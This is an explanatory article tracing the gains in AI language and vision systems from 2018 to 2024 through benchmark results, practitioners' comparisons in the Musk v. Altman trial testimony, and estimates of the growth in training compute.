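# How AI practitioners described the change in language and vision systems from 2018 to 2024, and the part computing power played in it

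## What language and vision systems could do in 2018 and in 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, computer systems that handle language and images went from narrow tools to general assistants and image generators. In 2018 a strong language system could sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or mark the words in a paragraph that answered a question, but it usually needed separate training for each job. By 2024 a single system could do both on request, and could also write essays and working computer programs and describe photographs. Many of the people who built these systems attributed the change to larger computers and the money spent on them, and some used comparisons between animals to show how large the change was.

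### Basic concepts

The systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a sentence or a picture into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A trained network is called a *model*, and its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the training data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

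Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first, general stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Text needs no hand labelling for this, because the next or missing token is the right answer. Later training adapts the model. In 2018 this usually meant *fine-tuning* it on labelled examples of one task. By 2023 developers relied on *post-training*, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools.

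Nearly all the language models discussed here are *transformers*, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. At every layer, a transformer updates its representation of each token with information from other tokens in the passage, and it calculates from the text how much weight to give each one. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions or tasks.

### Language systems in 2018

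OpenAI's first GPT model, which people now call GPT-1, appeared in 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Pretraining adjusted the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses, Θ stands for the parameters, and P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The better the model predicts the books, the higher the sum.

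To apply the model to a task, the team added a new output layer and trained the whole network again on labelled examples, usually for three passes over the data. They also had to recast each task as a string of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, their program joined the passage, the question and a candidate answer into one sequence for each candidate, then picked the answer whose sequence scored highest. The method beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 datasets. On one of the others, which had only about 2,500 training examples, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 56% of the time, close to chance.

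Google's BERT followed in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built one version with 110 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1, and another with 340 million. They pretrained both on books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 used only the words to the left. The extra context helped with comprehension tasks but left BERT poorly suited to writing text. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips, but each task still needed a separate copy of the model.

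The standard benchmark for language systems was GLUE, a set of nine English tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it because most language-understanding models served one specific task and struggled with unfamiliar kinds of text. The tasks are small and closed, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, or whether one sentence implies another. The team added a diagnostic set of harder sentence pairs. In one pair, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. The team's baseline systems handled strong cues from individual words well but handled logical structure of this kind badly.

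Neither GPT-1 nor BERT could hold a conversation. GPT-1 could continue a passage, but it had not been trained to reply to requests, and its developers tested it almost entirely on classification and choosing between given answers.

### Vision systems in 2018

The most mature vision systems of 2018 assigned photographs to categories. They were usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures whose standard version has 1,000 categories. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) described a network that first learned to predict the hashtags on nearly a billion Instagram images. After further training on ImageNet, it named the right category for 84.2% of the test pictures, which was a record and 4.6 percentage points higher than the same network achieved without the Instagram training. This type of classifier produced only a single label for each picture,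 such as "school bus", and gave no information about where the bus was or what was happening around it.

In 2018, captioning systems could write a sentence about an image, but it was often unreliable. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that the systems of the time tended to name objects that were not in the picture. Systems that scored best on the usual measures did not always make fewer of these errors, because the measures compared captions with reference captions, not with the image. The systems that made the most errors tended to follow patterns in language, adding words that commonly occur together.

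*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, then the state of the art in image generation, in September 2018. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. BigGAN had two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and trained on eight times as many images at each step. It raised the best Inception Score, an automatic measure that rewards varied and recognisable images, from 52.5 to 166.5 for small images, compared with 233 for real photographs. It also made images of up to 512 by 512 pixels. Training remained unstable, and the team had to stop each run before the network collapsed.

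A BigGAN user could pick a category from a list and trade variety for quality. The model could not accept a written description, so the user could not request a particular dog doing a particular thing in a particular place.

### What a leading critic thought was missing

In January 2018, before GPT-1 and BERT appeared, the psychologist Gary Marcus questioned how far deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could go. His paper *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten weaknesses in the method. He wrote that the networks needed too many examples, carried over poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and struggled with inferences that went beyond the text. They also could not easily separate causes from correlations or cope with a changing world. Engineers could not easily see why a network gave an answer, build existing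 knowledge into it, trust its answers or guarantee its behaviour inside a larger product.

Most of the list rested on one argument about generalisation. Marcus held that a network does well on cases that lie between its training examples and fails on cases outside them. In the 1990s, Marcus had trained small networks, using only even numbers, to return whatever number they were given. They handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, returning 14 for 15, for instance. Marcus saw the same fault in current systems. The researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Other groups had got vision networks to label a sticker-covered parking sign as a refrigerator and a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle.

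Marcus also gave examples of questions that any adult can answer without special training, such as whether a salad can be made out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to tackle these with deep learning. Chatbots had also disappointed. Facebook had launched its assistant M in 2015 as a general-purpose helper, but had since cut it back to narrow jobs such as calendar entries. Marcus proposed keeping deep learning as one tool among several and looking for different methods for problems that called for common sense or open-ended understanding.

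The critique was a largely accurate description of the systems of early 2018, and the results for GPT-1 and BERT later that year did not overturn it. Later systems tested the critique's prediction that open-ended language would need other kinds of tools.

### The same tasks in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Like GPT-1, it is a transformer that learned in pretraining to predict the next token, but it also accepts images, and its post-training used human judgements of its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no figure for the model's size or training compute. The same model handled different tasks without needing a new output layer or a separate copy for each. The user wrote an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model continued the text.

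**Answering questions.** OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a range of exams designed for humans. On a simulated American bar exam, which includes essays and practical legal writing, it scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. OpenAI reported these results for its own product, and some of the exam questions had appeared in the training data. It ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

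Marcus's questions about shirts and carrots resemble those in some benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning cannot handle such problems. However, multiple-choice results do not establish how a model reaches its answers, and one of his ten complaints still applied almost in full, as OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still invented facts, made reasoning errors and was not fully reliable.

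**Writing a page of text.** In 2018 neither GPT-1 nor BERT had a score for essay writing. In 2023 GPT-4's essays for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study, scored 4 out of 6, near the middle of the human range. On two American school-leaving exams in English language and literature, it scored 2 out of 5, no better than GPT-3.5. So GPT-4 could write a coherent page on almost any subject, but examiners found the page ordinary or worse. It did improve on GPT-3.5 in answering everyday requests. Human raters compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2%.

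**Writing code.** GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 67.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. An April 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 87.6%, according to a copy of OpenAI's results on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Scores rose more steeply on harder problems. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 difficult exercises from the practice site LeetCode, and its rating on the programming contest site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) put GPT-4's successor o1 at the 89th percentile on Codeforces questions. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before replying, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

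To show that GPT-4 could interpret images, OpenAI gave it a three-panel picture of a phone adapter and asked what was funny about it. The model described each panel, identified the plug as a bulky connector once common on computer monitors, and explained that the joke was plugging it into a modern phone. A 2018 captioning system could not take a question. However, OpenAI chose this example, and a single example cannot establish an error rate to compare with Rohrbach and colleagues' count of invented objects.

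By 2023, users of image generators no longer had to choose from a list of categories. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released that autumn, drew pictures from descriptions in ordinary sentences. In February 2024 the company showed Sora, which produced videos of up to a minute from written descriptions. The Inception Score measures how recognisable and varied a set of images is, but not whether an image matches a request. No common score connects these systems with BigGAN, so the difference in image generation between 2018 and 2024 is clearest in what users could ask for.

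### The record on four benchmarks

The record for language systems consists of scores, mostly from four benchmarks. They describe the best or best-known systems at each date, and models have since surpassed them.

| Benchmark | Published | Best score in its first tests | Human score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 80.5 (October 2018), 88.4 (July 2019) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 (by March 2021) |
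| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | 34.5% for lay people, about 89.8% for experts | 86.4% (March 2023), 86.5% (April 2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 40% to 90% | 50.3% (June 2022), 72.2% (April 2024), 94.8% (September 2024) |

Language systems passed the human score on the GLUE benchmark little more than a year after its release. GPT-1 scored 72.8 and BERT 80.5. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, then measured people on the same tasks. They hired non-experts, gave them brief instructions and 20 examples per task, and obtained an average of 87.1, when the best system stood at 83.9. Within about six weeks, a new system had reached 88.4. But this average overstated the systems' ability. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best models scored 0.42 on GLUE's diagnostic sentence pairs, where guessing gives 0 and human experts had averaged 0.80.

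SuperGLUE was that team's replacement for GLUE. It kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added others that most educated English speakers could solve but systems of the time could not. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, against 89.8 for people, and the team expected the gap to be hard to close. It closed in less than two years, with Microsoft's model DeBERTa scoring 90.3 according to Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In *DeBERTa* (2020), the model's developers called the result a milestone but added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

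Their caution is justified partly by how the human scores were measured. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human score on SuperGLUE's task of judging whether one sentence follows from another came from the majority vote of five hired workers on a random sample of 100 test items. A model that passes such a score has beaten a small panel of briefly trained people on a narrow exercise.

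*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that people have to study, including law, medicine, physics and history. GLUE and SuperGLUE had tested skills that nearly every adult has. MMLU also dropped training on the task, and a model saw at most five examples in its prompt before the question. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 25%, the result expected from guessing among four options. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. A smaller model fine-tuned on other question-answering data scored 48.9%.

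GPT-3.5 later scored 70.0%, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, just below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for experts. The expert figure is a rough estimate, based on the scores of human test takers at the 95th percentile where such data existed and on educated guesses where it did not. It assumes strong specialist knowledge in every subject at once, so it does not describe any real person.

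Results on MATH surprised forecasters most plainly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American school competitions. In an easy one, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles a boy could pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). A computer checks only the final answer. The best language model got 6.9%. Six university students, who had an hour for 20 problems, got between 40% and 90%. The student who got 40% disliked mathematics, and those who got 90% included a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in model size and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that larger models alone would not solve the test and that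 researchers would need new methods.

Fifteen months later a model with 540 billion parameters, or about 5 × 10¹¹, passed 50%. This was Google's Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built from an existing general model named PaLM. Their figures allow a partial check on the forecast:

- PaLM, at the same size and without the additions, scored 8.8%.
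- Further training on web pages and scientific papers rich in mathematics raised this to 33.6%.
- Having the model write 64 solutions to each problem, and taking the most common final answer, brought it to 50.3%.

The claim about size alone held up fairly well, at least for PaLM. But the timetable it implied was wrong, because the missing methods turned out to be simple and came quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried one of them in 2021, letting models write out their steps before answering. They found that it lowered accuracy, whereas Minerva normally worked this way.

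The 2024 MATH scores are hard to compare. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2% in April. In September, o1 scored 94.8%, compared with only 60.3% for GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, according to *openai GPT o1* (2024), a Korean-language summary of OpenAI's results. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been so much worse than GPT-4 Turbo, and the two sets of figures probably reflect different questions, prompts or scoring. OpenAI's evaluation code, *simple-evals*, scores o1 and later models on a subset of 500 problems. A gap of a few points between two MATH scores may therefore mean little, but the rise from 7% to above 90% is far too large to be explained by differences in testing.

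No single test covers the whole period, because each distinguishes between models only within a limited range of ability. Once models pass the human score on GLUE, more and more of the items they still miss are ambiguous or wrongly marked, so a better model can score only slightly higher. The harder tests can't distinguish between weaker models. RoBERTa, a 2019 model of BERT's design, scored 27.9% on MMLU even after fine-tuning, so BERT itself would probably have scored about the same as random guessing. The rules also changed, from fine-tuning on each task in GLUE to giving the model a handful of examples in the prompt in MMLU. Nobody can therefore add up the gains on successive tests to get one figure for progress since 2018. Still, researchers repeatedly designed tests to be too hard for existing models, and models reached the human scores on them within one to four years.

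The best systems of 2024 are now well behind. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3% on MMLU and 98.1% on the MATH subset in 2025, so neither test had much further use. Researchers moved on to harder material such as *MathNet* (2026), a collection of 30,676 Olympiad-level problems on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% in the spring of 2026. Models have since moved from competition problems to open questions in research mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI rated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, of September 2025, at about 147 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, of March 2026, at about 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

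## How practitioners described the difference

Test scores give no single figure for the change since 2018, and several people who worked on the systems have described it by comparing models to animals or schoolchildren. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, testified in a California courtroom on 11 May 2026 that the difference between OpenAI's 2017 and 2024 models was "like the difference between an ant and a cat", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

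### The ant, the cat and the big computer

Sutskever was a witness in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. OpenAI's reasons for wanting investors therefore mattered to the case.

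According to Sutskever, an OpenAI program's win over an elite human player at the video game Dota 2 in August 2017 convinced the founders that further progress would take far more computing power. They began to discuss what he called "outlandish ideas" for getting it, including a for-profit company. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he told the jury, as quoted in WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). He reasoned that the brain is itself a big computer, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, or connections between them.

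The brain is good evidence that a very large network can be intelligent, but poor evidence that a smaller one cannot be, and it doesn't show how much computation a machine would need to learn what a person learns. Comparing the models of the time with the brain does give a sense of how far they were from the founders' target. If one parameter counts as one synapse, which is a very loose equivalence, GPT-1 had about a millionth of the brain's connections in 2018, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had about 1/570 of them.

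In comparing the ant with the cat, Sutskever was also comparing systems built for different purposes and trained in different ways, so larger computers can explain only part of the difference between them. OpenAI had no GPT model in 2017. Its best-known system was the Dota program, which learned by reinforcement learning and could not read or write. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, visited OpenAI before his company invested and saw a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube, but nothing that fitted Microsoft's commercial interests, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. By 2024 OpenAI was selling a general assistant. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, four months before it released o1, so the last models he knew as an insider were of GPT-4's generation.

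Sutskever was also recalling in 2026, knowing the outcome, what the founders had thought nine years earlier. A 2018 email from Musk to the other founders supports part of his account. Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk and OpenAI were opponents in court, but they agreed that building advanced AI was expensive.

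Scott's testimony is useful because it describes a prediction made before the results were in. He said OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing resources. Most people at Microsoft were very sceptical, but the later models bore the prediction out. Because the prediction named both data and computing, its success does not show how much each contributed.

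Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury about a February 2018 staff meeting on Musk's departure. He said OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time which technical path would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Taken together, the testimony suggests that the founders were confident they needed a much bigger computer well before anyone at OpenAI knew what to run on it.

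### Sutskever's interests

Sutskever still owned shares in OpenAI, the company he was describing. They were worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Musk was seeking about $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, to go to the nonprofit, and a win could have disrupted OpenAI's plans to go public.

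*Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), from the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, called Sutskever's testimony favourable to OpenAI and found his explanation of the need for funding compelling. Sutskever also said he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, seized on this because Musk's case depended on such promises.

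But Sutskever's record with Altman and OpenAI makes it unlikely that he was simply reciting the company's case. He spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, gave the board a 52-page document that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and voted in November 2023 to dismiss him. Days later he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the company would otherwise collapse. On the witness stand he repeated that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". After leaving OpenAI, he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He gave up little by repeating his criticism in court, however, because he had already discussed the document in a deposition.

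According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. In the same interview, he said the "age of scaling" began in about 2020, so the first three years covered by his ant-to-cat comparison fall in what he called an age of research.

His financial interest matters little for the claim that the models improved enormously, which the benchmark results also support, but it matters more for the claim that OpenAI had to turn to investors. Even if OpenAI needed large computers, it did not necessarily need investors to pay for them. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo argued this when cross-examining Altman, noting that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion in a year as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he did not think he could have got much more than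 $200 billion into a nonprofit by any route, and that the nonprofit benefited from whatever the for-profit company raised. OpenAI's lawyers put the nonprofit's assets at roughly that sum. The court did not decide who was right, because the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed his claims.

### Toddlers, high-schoolers and PhDs

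Other people from OpenAI have compared its models to stages of human education. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling very powerful AI, published a long essay in June 2024 that ranked the company's models from preschooler to smart high-schooler. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a similar ranking in a public talk the same month. Altman gave another in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.

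| Model | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | Toddler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | | | Expert with a PhD |

All three rankings put the models in the same order, which matches the test scores, but the rankings differ in the level they assign to each model. GPT-3 is a toddler in one and a high-school student in another, a difference of more than ten years for the same model. Murati and Aschenbrenner, speaking in the same month, agreed on GPT-4 but not on its predecessor, so one of them implied a much larger improvement between the two models than the other did. Sutskever's comparison fits none of these rankings. He likened OpenAI's models of 2024 to a cat, while Altman likened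 GPT-4, released a year before, to a college student.

The disagreement arises because the comparisons have no unit. A school year is a fixed length of time for a child, but nobody has defined what a model must do to advance by one. A speaker can use the rankings to say that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3, but not to establish whether that step was bigger than the one before it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the series, as Aschenbrenner did when he used it to introduce a forecast.

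Each of the three also had something to gain from a ranking that showed a steep rise. Altman was presenting a new product, and Murati was a senior executive at OpenAI, which made all the models. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI by the time of his essay, but was setting up an investment firm focused on AGI. The rankings may still be accurate, but their agreement on a dramatic rise is weaker evidence than it would be if they had come from three unconnected observers.

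### Strong at exams, weak elsewhere

The label "smart high-schooler" also fits poorly because a model's abilities are far more uneven than a person's. A student's school year is a fair guide to much of what the student can do, since people's abilities tend to go together. GPT-4 did very well on a bar exam that few high-school students could pass, yet it did poorly in programming contests and on English exams written for those students, so no single age fits all of its results.

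Exams also don't test much of what a sixteen-year-old can do, such as holding a summer job, remembering what the manager asked for last week, and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. In 2023, GPT-4 kept no memory from one conversation to the next, and most of its exam questions came with everything needed to answer them. A high exam score was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could carry out a project over several weeks, though it would have been fairly good evidence for a student.

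Aschenbrenner anticipated much of this. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect, and that GPT-4 outdid smart high-schoolers at some tasks while failing at others. He attributed many of the failures to a lack of tools, memory and time to work through a problem, among other things, and considered these gaps fixable. Results from programming contests offer some support. GPT-4 had done badly at them, but o1, which was trained in long reasoning, did well only eighteen months later. However, contest problems are short and have answers that a computer can check, so the result is much less informative about long and loosely defined work.

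Image generation fits the school-age scale worst. BigGAN's best pictures in 2018 were already more realistic than anything a schoolchild could draw, but it could not follow a simple written request that a preschooler would understand. Later systems improved mostly at following requests, and a ranking by age would not show that progress.

### How the change looked to investors

Scott saw the change from inside Microsoft, which had to decide whether to pay for it. He told the jury that his colleagues' doubts were "sort of hard to imagine at this point, given where AI has gotten". Karan Girotra, a professor of operations and technology at Cornell Tech who did not help build the systems, made a similar point to the Associated Press in a report carried by WTOP News. Girotra said OpenAI was a risky investment in its early years because AI was so uncertain, and described current spending as "traditional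 investment in something we know works", like building a car factory ahead of demand.

Investment is one measurable sign of the change. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and $10 billion in 2023. These amounts reflect what investors expected to earn as well as what the models could do, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could have lost even the $10 billion.

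## How training compute grew and who paid for it

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). They usually calculate it either from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the chips used to train it.

### Two ways to count

For a language model of the usual transformer design, the calculation from model size is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

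The 6 comes from the work done on a single token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training then goes backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

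If a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, and for these models the formula includes only the parameters each token uses.

OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so outsiders have estimated its training compute from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × top speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × time

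Chips fall well short of their top speed in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30% to 50% as the usual share for large training runs. The figures for GPT-4 go back to Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that drew on unnamed sources. About 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips reportedly ran for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% of their top speed. That top speed is 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay from before the model's release. With the middle of each range, the sum is:

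25,000 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵, but the estimate is less certain than this narrow spread suggests because every input except the chip's speed comes from the same unconfirmed reporting. Epoch AI also relies on secondhand reports for GPT-4 and puts its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ in its least certain class, where the true figure could be about 30 times higher or lower. The class reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its class indicates.

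The two calculations tend to agree when researchers can do both. OpenAI used both on AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It estimated about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the five or six days that two graphics cards ran, and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ from counting the operations.

Epoch AI has had to estimate the training compute of some secretive developers' models, including leading language models of 2024, from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to work out how much compute a model with a given score probably used. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave these estimates out of studies of whether more compute brings higher scores, because the estimates already assume that it does.

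### The growth rate

In May 2018, shortly before GPT-1 appeared, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. If it had doubled every two years, following the long-standing trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, it would have risen only sevenfold.

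OpenAI attributed the growth mostly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most notable results used between one and eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, the largest used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit. New training methods, faster connections and Google's custom AI chips then raised that limit. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs of early 2018 had still cost less than $10 million to buy, which left plenty of room to spend more. It also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

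The trend slowed. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of March 2023 would have used about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. AlphaGo Zero was also an odd place to end the series, because most of its compute went into simulating games to learn from. Estimates of its total differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. The two may have counted the simulated games differently.

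Epoch AI found in May 2024 that training compute grew more slowly after 2018, even when AlphaGo Zero and a related program were left out. Among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, compute grew about fivefold a year over the whole period from 2010, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One possible reason is that researchers before 2018 were catching up with existing hardware. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large, purpose-built clusters, which take longer to put together. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, and the date of the slowdown depends on which models are included.

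The training compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started with far less compute than the largest systems in other fields. They caught up in about mid-2020, around the time of GPT-3, and their compute then grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

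Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model would have taken 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which appeared that March, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, which appeared that December, took 5 × 10²⁵. The projections were close to these estimates, but Epoch AI had included both models in the data it used to calculate the rate. Using only data from before GPT-3, a forecaster could have justified any rate from threefold to sevenfold a year.

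### A million-fold or a few thousand-fold

Language models started with relatively little training compute and then caught up, so the total increase since 2018 depends on the starting point. The pairs below use Epoch AI's estimates.

| Earlier system | Later system | Rise | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 (1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | GPT-4, March 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 1.2 million-fold | 19-fold |
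| BERT, larger version, October 2018 (2.8 × 10²⁰) | GPT-4 | 75,000-fold | 13-fold |
| Image classifier trained on Instagram hashtags, May 2018 (8.7 × 10²¹) | GPT-4 | 2,400-fold | 5-fold |
| OpenAI's Dota 2 program, August 2017 (6.0 × 10²⁰) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (3.8 × 10²⁵) | 63,000-fold | 5-fold |

The image classifier used about 480 times as much compute as GPT-1, although it came out a month earlier. So a large part of the million-fold rise from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was possible with 2018 hardware, but nobody had yet decided to use that hardware to train a much larger language model. The 2,400-fold figure better measures the growth of the biggest training runs in any field, while the million-fold figure measures the growth in compute for OpenAI's own language models.

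The last row most closely matches Sutskever's ant and cat, if the Dota program was the ant. The compute figure for GPT-4o is among the less certain ones, because OpenAI did not disclose it and Epoch AI probably estimated it from test scores.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training. In Epoch AI's list of models up to September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used the most training compute, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

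### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI estimated how much of the growth in training compute among the largest models since 2018 came from adding chips, running them for longer and using faster ones.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 23-fold |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 13-fold |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 8-fold |

Increases in the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of chips multiply to about 3.6-fold growth a year. This is slightly less than the measured 4.2-fold because developers disclosed different details for different models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also have got better at keeping their chips busy, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models, and the gain was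 small.

Better chip design accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest came from developers choosing to use more hardware for longer, which cost more.

### What a cluster has to do

A single chip would take too long to train a large model. *GPT-4 Predictions* assumes that Nvidia's V100, a leading chip until 2020, performed about 60 trillion operations a second in practice. At that speed, one V100 would have taken about 165 years to train GPT-3.

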